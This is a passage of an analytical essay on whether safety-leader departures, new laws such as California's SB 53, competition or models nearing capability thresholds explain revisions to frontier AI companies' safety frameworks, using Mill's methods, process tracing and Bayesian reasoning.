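The second version of Meta's framework, published 97 days after SB 53 took effect, has five additions that resemble the law's requirements, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Meta now covers models trained with 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure California uses, while the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Meta also added loss of control, a yearly review, a report with each major release, and a protected way for employees to report breaches. The law could explain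 all five additions without Alexandr Wang's arrival as chief AI officer.

But California's SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds, so it can't explain why Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" or why Google DeepMind merged its two hacking levels.

### The price of an unmet promise

A law can also push a company to weaken its framework. Suppose a company has promised four safety drills a year and holds none. Before 2026, it risked embarrassment. Under SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can face a civil penalty, even though the law never required it to promise the drills. The company could start holding them, but deleting the promise and publishing a justification would be cheaper.

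For a large developer, $1 million is a small sum. The European maximum is more serious, at €600 million, or 3 percent, for a company with €20 billion in turnover.

Google DeepMind may have made this kind of edit when it replaced its promise to update the framework every year with a promise to review it. California requires only a yearly review, with updates "as appropriate". The old promise would have required Google DeepMind to change the text even if nothing needed changing.

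The argument is weaker for Anthropic, which dropped its pause commitment 54 days after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic says it meets its legal duties through other documents, including its compliance framework, so breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy might not have led to a penalty. But SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and that rule isn't limited to one document. A company that kept promising a pause it no longer intended to make could have had a legal problem, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

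Companies also dropped unmet promises before these laws applied. Anthropic did so in October 2024 and, according to critics, OpenAI did so in April 2025. The laws added to the reasons companies already had for dropping such promises.

The dates give the legal explanation little support. Only two of the 13 revisions came within 90 days after one of these laws took effect or became enforceable, compared with four after a leadership change. Five revisions came before any of the legal duties in the table applied. The legal explanation therefore rests on the matching text, which must be read carefully because the influence ran both ways. Williams and Freund note that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. Google DeepMind's review clause is good evidence because it appeared after the code.

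### A model close to the line

When a model approaches a threshold, its developer can build the next safeguard, change the threshold, or conclude that the model is still below it. Building the safeguard may require revising the framework, and changing the threshold always does. A conclusion that the model is still below the threshold leaves the framework unchanged, so it won't appear in a list of revisions.

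If model capability drives revisions, we would expect companies to edit the rules their models are about to trigger and leave more distant ones alone. Anthropic's record fits this well. It narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first had to apply the standard. It rewrote its AI research threshold in April and July 2026, then told investors that November that it had met the threshold. In its change log, Anthropic describes this threshold as "difficult to operationalize", which is more plausible if staff were trying to apply it than if they expected to need it in ten years.

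Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also fits this explanation. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". According to Williams and Freund, the old rules gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described feeling that pressure, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

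OpenAI is the main counterexample. Its Astra model reached the Critical level for hacking in 2026, and OpenAI released it without first revising its framework. A revision is more useful when a model is near a threshold, but a company can still rely on a general rule such as "sufficiently minimize" and revise the framework later.

### Competitors

Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each added or widened a clause that made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors did. Their safety staff turnover in those months was very different. OpenAI had lost several safety leaders, Anthropic had replaced its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Google DeepMind had no known change. Competition or imitation therefore explains the similar clauses better than turnover does.

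Meta later did the opposite and stopped discounting dangers that competitors' models already posed, so competition doesn't determine what a company will write. Competition can explain why frameworks drifted in one direction, but it explains little about when each revision came out, because all four companies faced strong competitors throughout the period.

Competition can also make a framework stricter, as with Anthropic's promise to try to match competitors' better protections. Anthropic originally hoped its policy would encourage other companies to adopt similar ones, which it called a "race to the top", and it says the policy did encourage OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do so.

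### Growth, investors and the calendar

In July 2026, Anthropic limited who sees completely unredacted risk reports and gave its "ongoing growth" as one reason. There is much less evidence that fundraising or share offerings explain the revisions. Investors might dislike a public promise to stop releasing products, and lawyers preparing a share sale would probably want every promise to be precise. A company that expected to sell shares might therefore loosen its framework and reorganise its management in the same year. OpenAI described its July 2026 changes to the Preparedness work as streamlining before a stock-market listing, but it had not revised the framework by early December. Anthropic's change log covers nine versions and never mentions investors, though a company would be unlikely to list them as a reason for changing a safety rule.

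Scheduled reviews explain the steady pace of revisions at Google DeepMind better than the pace at the other companies. Anthropic's intervals between revisions range from 27 to 392 days, which doesn't look like a schedule. OpenAI promised in April 2025 to review its framework at least once a year, and version 2 was still in place almost 20 months later, although a review can end without changes.

Review deadlines will matter more in 2027. OpenAI must assess its governance document within 12 months of SB 53 taking effect, which means by 1 January, the day New York's law comes into force. Google DeepMind and Meta have reviews due by April. If several companies publish revisions early in the year, some will come only a few months after the leadership changes of summer and autumn 2026, but the deadlines would have led to revisions at much the same time without those changes.

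### Three causal patterns

In the direct pattern, a safety leader who had resisted a revision leaves, and the company then adopts it because that resistance is gone. In the reverse pattern, the leader leaves because of a draft revision, which the company publishes later.

The third pattern, a common cause, would leave the same public record. Suppose executives decide to release models faster. The head of safety disagrees and resigns in March, and the company removes a slow test from its framework in May. The departure comes first, but the company would have removed the test even if the head of safety had stayed.

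A common cause can make departures and revisions occur together even if neither affects the other. Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance of deciding to speed up in any quarter, and whether a safety leader leaves has no effect on the framework's text. When the company decides to speed up, a safety leader has a 50 percent chance of leaving and the framework has a 60 percent chance of being revised. In other quarters, the chances are 10 and 15 percent.

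A leader then leaves in 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18 percent of quarters. Both events happen in 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 7.2 percent. So 40 percent of the quarters with a departure also have a revision, compared with about 20 percent of those without one. An outsider would see that revisions are about twice as likely in quarters with a departure and might conclude that departures cause them. The difference would disappear among the quarters when the company had decided to speed up, but outsiders rarely know when a company has made that decision.

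A factor that affects only the revision doesn't create this false pattern. The Paris deadline led to new text at Google DeepMind whether or not anyone was about to leave. Such factors still make individual cases misleading, because a departure just before a deadline will seem to have influenced the revision.

| Factor | Effect on the framework | Possible effect on safety leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Summit deadline | New text by a fixed date | None likely |
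| Scheduled review | New text, if the review finds a need | None likely |
| New law | More procedure, fewer unmet promises | New posts, or new duties for old ones |
| Model near a threshold | New safeguards or a moved line | Disputes over release; new hires |
| Competition | Clauses about competitors; looser or matching rules | Offers from competitors; disputes over speed |
| Growth or a share sale | Tighter secrecy, more cautious promises | Reorganisations and executive departures |
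| Decision to release faster | Shorter or more automated tests | Resignations in protest |

Laws mostly affect framework revisions by setting deadlines, but they could sometimes prompt leadership changes too. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's internal governance, which gives the company a reason to put someone clearly in charge. OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness in the last days before the law took effect. The timing may be a coincidence, since Sam Altman said the job was needed because of what models could now do.

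OpenAI's hurried tests of GPT-4o in May 2024 look like the result of a decision to release faster, and Jan Leike resigned days later, complaining about the company's priorities. But OpenAI didn't revise its framework for another eleven months. A shared cause is more plausible in spring 2025, because version 2 of the framework relied more on automated tests and followed a disputed report that OpenAI had shortened its testing. A decision to speed up could explain both the revision and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's move, but nothing he is known to have written connects his move to the pace of releases.

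The reverse pattern is most plausible for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic when version 3.0 had been in preparation for about a year. If drafts often drove leaders out, some would presumably wait for the final text and leave soon after publication. But no safety leadership change at any of the four companies followed a revision within 90 days. With so few departures, this is only weak evidence against the reverse pattern.

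### The reasons companies give

Companies have publicly given most of these reasons. OpenAI cited the law as a reason for its governance document and the approach of dangerous capabilities as a reason for version 2. Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 included an "anti-regulatory political climate".

These statements are useful but incomplete. Companies are expected to explain changes under the Seoul pledge, the European code and SB 53, so they will give a reason whether or not it was the deciding one. SB 53 requires "a justification", which a company can write after it has made the decision. The lawyers who run updates to OpenAI's governance document have good reason to choose explanations that are accurate and easy to defend. Announcements also leave out edits, as Google DeepMind's did in September 2025, and the reason given for the whole revision may not apply to those edits.

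People inside one company can also disagree about why it acted. Karnofsky wrote that he didn't think a new realisation about weak regulation had prompted version 3.0, because the political situation wasn't new. He gave more weight to the old policy's design flaws. He and the company may each have described the part of the decision that mattered most to them.

A better check is whether a company behaves as its explanation predicts. If Anthropic gave up the pause because it could not act alone, it should want rules that bind every developer. The policy does recommend that third parties judge the safety arguments of all leading developers, and Anthropic says it will advocate for stronger rules. Williams and Freund think its efforts still fall short of what its own reasoning requires, though they acknowledge that the political environment makes it hard to do more.

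## Can so few cases show that one event caused another?

Thirteen revisions and 16 leadership changes are too few to show statistically whether departures loosened any of the frameworks. Political scientists have the same problem with revolutions and wars, which are also rare and have many possible causes. They usually compare a few similar cases, or study a single case closely for evidence of how one event led to another. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic establishes very little. Studying a single revision closely could give a much firmer answer, but the best evidence would be in documents the companies haven't published.

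### Mill's methods

Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* explains and criticises two ways of comparing cases that the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in 1843. With the method of agreement, a researcher collects cases in which the same event happened and looks for the one circumstance they all share. With the method of difference, the researcher compares a case in which the event happened with one in which it didn't. If the two cases differ in only one other respect, that difference is the cause or an indispensable part of it.

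The method of agreement cannot show that a safety leader's departure caused OpenAI's revision of April 2025 or Anthropic's of February 2026. Both revisions loosened important rules, and both came two or three weeks after a safety leader left their post. But both companies also faced strong competitors, had models approaching a threshold, and had started drafting the revisions before the leader left. Any of these could be the cause.

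Anthropic's version 2.2 creates the opposite problem. It loosened a security rule in May 2025, with no known leadership change in the previous six months. Mill's methods work by elimination, so one case of the effect without the supposed cause is enough to rule that cause out. Taken literally, the method of agreement would rule out departures as a cause of any revision because of this one edit to a footnote.

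Mill's method of difference requires two companies that are alike in everything except turnover, but OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in who approves changes, how precise their first rules were, and whether a small edit gets its own version number. Both companies loosened their frameworks, so there is no difference in that outcome to explain. They do differ in the number of revisions. OpenAI had 11 leadership changes and one revision, while Anthropic had three leadership changes and eight revisions. Applying the method to these counts would suggest that departures prevent revisions, but it is much more plausible that Anthropic has more revisions because it numbers its small edits.

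A large experiment avoids this difficulty because the unusual features of its subjects tend to balance out between the groups. Seawright, who writes on case-study methods, points out that this cannot happen when each group is a single case. If Anthropic, the only company in the low-turnover group, is unusually inclined to rewrite its rules, no other company in the group can offset that.

Mill set out methods for finding causes by comparing cases, but he rejected them for social science. He thought that anyone who argued this way about the affairs of nations should be "sent back to learn the elements" of an easier science. He preferred to reason more as astronomers do, deducing what should happen from known principles. *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* (Kurzman, 2025) reports that few social scientists had heard of the methods in 1970, yet within a decade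 they were standard.

### Lieberson's objection

In *Small N's and big conclusions*, Lieberson identifies four assumptions that researchers have to make when they use Mill's methods on a few cases: the cause always produces the effect, everything has been measured correctly, the effect has only one cause, and causes don't interact. He considers these unrealistic for most social processes, and all four fail here.

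The first fails because a departure could make a looser framework more likely without making it certain. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company didn't revise its framework for eleven months. That delay refutes the claim that such exits always lead to a prompt revision, but they could still raise the chance of one.

Sekhon found the same confusion in a debate about revolutions. Theda Skocpol had argued that foreign threats helped to cause the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, and Barbara Geddes collected evidence against this. Sekhon concluded that Geddes's evidence was convincing only against the claim that a foreign threat is a necessary or sufficient cause. Her data supported Skocpol's argument if it meant only that threats make revolutions more likely.

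Sekhon recommends comparing how often the effect occurs with and without the supposed cause. At the four companies, a revision followed 3 of the 16 leadership changes, or 19 percent, within 90 days. If each company's changes had fallen on random days, the expected figure would be about 16 percent. Even a large difference would not be enough to show causation, which depends on whether OpenAI, for example, would have published the same text in April 2025 if Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had still been head of Preparedness. Comparing frequencies can help answer that only if the periods with and without departures were otherwise similar.

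Measurement errors also matter more in small samples. If a little-known safety manager left Anthropic in early 2025 and no reporter noticed, Version 2.2 would be a supporting case rather than a counterexample. With only two or three revisions to study, that one mistake could reverse the conclusion, though it would hardly matter among 500.

The last two assumptions fail because laws, competition and more capable models can all lead a company to revise its framework, and a departure may matter only when combined with one of them. A head of safety who leaves when every model is far below the thresholds may have no effect on the rules. If the same person leaves just as a rule is about to delay a release, nobody may be left to defend it. A researcher who studied only one of these departures would conclude that departures are harmless or dangerous depending on which one it was.

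### Four tests for a single case

Mahoney, another political scientist, says a causal claim needs evidence that the first event happened, that the second happened, and that the first caused the second. Dates of departures and revisions help with the first two. For the third, researchers use process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence that each step from the supposed cause to its effect would leave.

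The claim has to be specific enough that we can look for evidence of it. One such claim is that a company adopted a looser clause because the safety leader who had been blocking it left. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests for such a claim, adapted from the work of Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in whether passing is necessary for the claim to be true and whether passing is sufficient to confirm it.

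Passing a straw-in-the-wind test is neither necessary nor sufficient to confirm a claim, so the result only makes the claim a little more or less plausible. Passing a hoop test is necessary but not sufficient, so failing eliminates the claim, but other claims may pass too. Passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient but not necessary, because a suspect holding a smoking gun is probably guilty, but a suspect without one may be guilty too. Passing a doubly decisive test is both necessary and sufficient, so passing confirms the claim and eliminates its rivals, while failing eliminates the claim.

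| Test | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Evidence to look for | Quiñonero Candela and OpenAI's version 2 | Mrinank Sharma and Anthropic's version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | The leader complained about the company's priorities | Fails: no complaint known | Passes weakly |
| Hoop | Yes | No | The leader left in the six months before the revision | Passes | Passes |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | A dated draft shows that the leader had blocked the clause | Not passed: no such draft known | Not passed: no such draft known |
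| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | Complete minutes show whether the leader's objection was the only thing delaying the clause | Public record can't answer | Public record can't answer |

Sharma wrote about pressure to set aside what matters most, but he did not name a specific clause. Quiñonero Candela's silence is only weak evidence against the claim, because people who change jobs within a company have good reason not to criticise it.

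The hoop test is more useful. Five of the 13 revisions fail it: all three at Google DeepMind, the one at Meta, and Anthropic's version 2.2. Failing the test makes the claim unlikely for those five revisions but doesn't strictly rule it out, because the six-month limit is arbitrary and some departures go unreported.

A stricter hoop test would be to check whether the clause was still undecided on the leader's last day. If the company had already approved it, the departure can't have made that approval possible. The public record doesn't show whether either case passes, because neither company is known to have said when it settled its most important clauses.

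The wording of the claim also affects what counts as evidence. Version 3.0 had been in drafting for a year before Sharma left, so his exit can't have prompted it. He could still have delayed it, since we would expect a long drafting period if somebody was objecting. His lack of formal power to stop the revision is better evidence that he didn't.

The same piece of evidence can also serve as different tests, depending on what we assume. OpenAI says Quiñonero Candela helped prepare version 2. If nobody ever helps write a policy they oppose, the claim that he was holding it back fails a hoop test. But he could have written most of the text and resisted one clause, in which case his involvement is only a straw in the wind. Collier finds a similar ambiguity in the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", where a suspect's apparent timidity clears him of a violent killing only if timid people never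 commit such crimes.

Collier also describes a test based on side effects. In the story, a man who plans to injure a racehorse practises on sheep first. The lame sheep are not part of the main crime, but they make Holmes's theory about it more plausible. Anthropic's decision to keep its protections in Sharma's own field is a similar side-effect clue, and it is straw-in-the-wind evidence against the claim.

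Single decisive tests are rare, and Holmes doesn't find one. He excludes two suspects with hoop tests, then relies on several weaker clues about the third, the horse. Elimination works only if the list of suspects is complete. The possible causes of a framework revision include competitors, new laws, more capable models and executives' private reasons. Outsiders can sometimes exclude a few of these, but never all of them.

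### How much a date is worth

Collier warned against taking the four categories rigidly, and Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, consider them unnecessary. In their view, evidence always supports a claim to some degree, and Bayes' rule gives the degree:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, before one looks at the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. The posterior odds are the odds one should give the claim after looking at the evidence.

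As an illustration, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a leader's exit led a company to loosen its framework, which gives prior odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. If the exit did cause the revision, the probability that a leader left in the six months before it would be very high, say 95 percent. If it didn't, the probability would still be 78 percent at a company that averages one leadership change every four months. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95 / 0.78, or 1.22, and the posterior odds are 0.52. The evidence raises the probability that the exit caused the revision from 30 percent to about 34 percent.

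Suppose the evidence is not the timing but a dated draft showing that the leader had blocked the clause. Companies rarely release drafts, so the chance of seeing one might be only 30 percent even if the claim were true. If the claim were false, the chance might be 2 percent. The ratio of these chances is 15, which raises the probability of the claim from 30 percent to about 87 percent.

| Starting belief | After a departure in the six months before | After finding no such departure | After a draft showing the leader blocked the clause |
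|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 2% | 63% |
| 30% | 34% | 9% | 87% |
| 50% | 55% | 18% | 94% |

The timing of a departure works as a hoop test. A departure at about the right time is only weak evidence that it led to a revision, but the lack of one should count heavily against that explanation. It would take about 14 independent pieces of evidence as weak as the timing to match the draft as evidence.

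Fairfield and Charman suggest measuring evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They treat about 3 decibels as barely noticeable and about 30 as decisive. The timing provides less than 1 decibel of evidence and the draft about 12, so even a draft like this would leave room for reasonable doubt.

Timing is stronger evidence at a company with less turnover. At Anthropic's rate of turnover, a leadership change falls in the six months before a given revision only 37 percent of the time. Using 37 percent instead of 78 percent raises the probability from 30 to about 52 percent. This overstates the case for Sharma, because there were eight revisions that the change could have preceded by coincidence.

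Failing to find a document is informative only if someone would probably have seen it had it existed. In the example, failing to find a draft would lower the probability from 30 to about 23 percent. But if companies are so secretive that the draft would surface only 3 percent of the time when the claim is true and 0.2 percent when it is false, failing to find it would lower the probability only to 29 percent. The lack of public documents showing that a leader blocked a clause is therefore poor evidence that none ever did.

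### Named rivals and interested witnesses

The claim that a leader's departure caused a framework revision could be false in several ways, and Fairfield and Charman advise comparing a claim with each rival explanation separately. One rival is that the leader resigned because of the draft revision. Under both explanations, we would expect the departure to come shortly before the revision, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1 and the timing doesn't help us choose.

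This rival explanation also makes some documents weaker evidence than they seem. A memo in which the leader objects to a clause is equally likely under both explanations, since the leader might have stopped the clause or might have lost the argument and quit. Suppose the chance of seeing such a memo is 30 percent under either explanation and 2 percent if the timing was a coincidence. If the original claim starts at 30 percent and the other 70 percent is split evenly between the rival explanation and coincidence, the memo raises the original claim to only about 45 percent. To raise it further, a document would have to show that the company left the clause out while the leader was there and put it back afterwards.

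Two rival explanations can also both be true. Competition may have made a company want a looser rule, and a departure may have made it easier to adopt. Fairfield and Charman would split such a case into separate possibilities, such as "mostly competition", "mostly the departure" and "both about equally". That keeps the arithmetic valid, but it is hard to say exactly how the evidence would differ between "mostly" and "about equally".

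Statements by people with something to protect need similar care. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "this source said this", rather than as the fact the source reported. OpenAI made its statement about Quiñonero Candela in reply to a reporter's question about his move. The company had an obvious reason to stress his involvement whether or not he had supported the whole text, so the statement is weaker evidence than the same words in an old email would be.

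Repeated evidence shouldn't count twice either. If three articles report the same interview, the first may be informative, but the other two add almost nothing.

### Are the probabilities just guesses?

Fairfield and Charman concede that researchers can't unambiguously specify the probabilities used in Bayesian process tracing, and that numbers can make vague judgments look precise. Zaks (2020) argues in *Updating Bayesian(s)* that the method, in its current state, introduces more bias than it corrects.

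Slightly overestimating the strength of each piece of evidence can produce a large error when the pieces are combined. Suppose a researcher starts with a 30 percent probability that a claim is true, then finds five independent clues and guesses that each is twice as likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Together the clues raise the probability to 93 percent. If the right ratio for each was 1.2, the probability should be only 52 percent.

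Starting with equal probabilities doesn't remove the subjective element. Two possible explanations each get 50 percent, but if the researcher divides one of them into three, the other drops to 25 percent without any new evidence. Gelman and Yao (2020) argue in *Holes in Bayesian statistics* that weak priors lead to terrible inferences and that subjective priors are incoherent.

Supporters reply that researchers make these judgements anyway. A journalist who calls a three-week gap suspicious, for example, has already assumed that such gaps are rare. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, credits the point to a colleague, Macartan Humphreys, who told him that Bayesian analysis makes such judgements more transparent and reliable. Once someone writes down a figure such as 78 percent, a reader can check it against the number of departures. *Understanding Bayesianism*, which responds to doubts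 like those Zaks raised, also takes a much more positive view of the method.

This is a good defence of the calculation about timing, where a rough coincidence rate can be estimated from the record. It is weaker for the draft, because the 30 and 2 percent are guesses about what companies keep and release. There, the arithmetic is probably most useful for locating a disagreement. If one person thinks an innocent company would have such a draft 2 percent of the time and another thinks 20 percent, they can argue about that difference instead of whether the company is trustworthy.

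### Which cases, and how many?

Choosing cases by their outcome can make unrelated events look connected. Geddes criticised Skocpol's research design for this, and Sekhon agreed that Skocpol had not supplied the data needed to compare how often revolutions happen with and without a foreign threat. Someone who studies only loosened frameworks and looks for a departure before each one will find plenty at a company with high turnover, but will miss the departures that were not followed by a loosened framework.

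Defenders of single-case research usually argue that it doesn't need a representative sample. If meeting minutes proved that a safety leader's departure allowed a clause to be adopted, the finding would hold however the researcher had chosen the case, but it would not show how often this happens. If the researcher chose the case because the revision came soon after the departure, the short gap can't also count as new evidence that the departure caused the revision.

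The four companies are also not fully separate cases. Leike and John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, and Dylan Scandinaro later moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. OpenAI's second framework credited ideas to Anthropic and Meta in its footnotes. If one company loosens a clause and the other three copy it, only the first change is an independent decision.

If the results at *n* companies have an average correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much information as results from *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent companies. With four companies and a correlation of 0.5, that is 4 / 2.5, or 1.6 companies. The true correlation is unknown, but it is clearly not zero.

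Comparing companies can overstate or understate the effect of a safety leader's exit when leaders move between them or the companies copy each other's rules. Suppose a strict safety leader moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, and as a result OpenAI's rules become slightly looser and Anthropic's slightly stricter. The gap between the companies grows by more than the exit alone would have caused. If Anthropic then copies OpenAI's looser rules to stay competitive, the gap shrinks, and the exit may seem to have had no effect.

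Process tracing is better than a comparison of companies at accounting for imitation between them, because it examines the documents for signs of copying. A footnote that credits a competitor, or a phrase that appears in one company's document months after another's, is evidence about where a clause came from, and it can count against the theory that a departure produced the clause.

### Records that would carry weight

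A complete series of dated drafts would be the most useful record. It would show when a clause first appeared, whether it disappeared, and whether it came back after someone left. Redlines, which mark the changes between drafts, could also identify who made each edit. But someone can make an edit on another person's orders, and drafts don't record arguments in meetings.

Approval minutes would help show what people argued when a framework was revised. At Anthropic, the relevant records would be the board's minutes and records of its consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and the chief executive's decisions would matter more. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk must confirm updates, so a dated refusal would be close to conclusive evidence that a change of director led to a revision if Meta adopted the same text under a new director.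 At Google DeepMind, an outsider wouldn't know whose minutes to request. Minutes are often short and lawyers may edit them, so they may omit objections that people raised.

Sworn testimony can fill some of these gaps. In testimony at the 2026 trial over Elon Musk's lawsuit, Mira Murati described a disputed safety review that no published framework or change log would have revealed. A witness under oath risks punishment for lying, but can still misremember or have a grudge, so testimony is strongest when it goes against the witness's own interests or matches a document from the time.

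Outsiders may have to wait for another lawsuit to see such records. Regulators could get them more easily, since the European code of practice requires companies that follow it to record how and why their frameworks changed. An investigator should also ask for the records of revisions made when no safety leader had recently left. If those records showed that safety leaders had objected to looser clauses and been overruled, it would be harder to argue that their presence had kept the rules strict.
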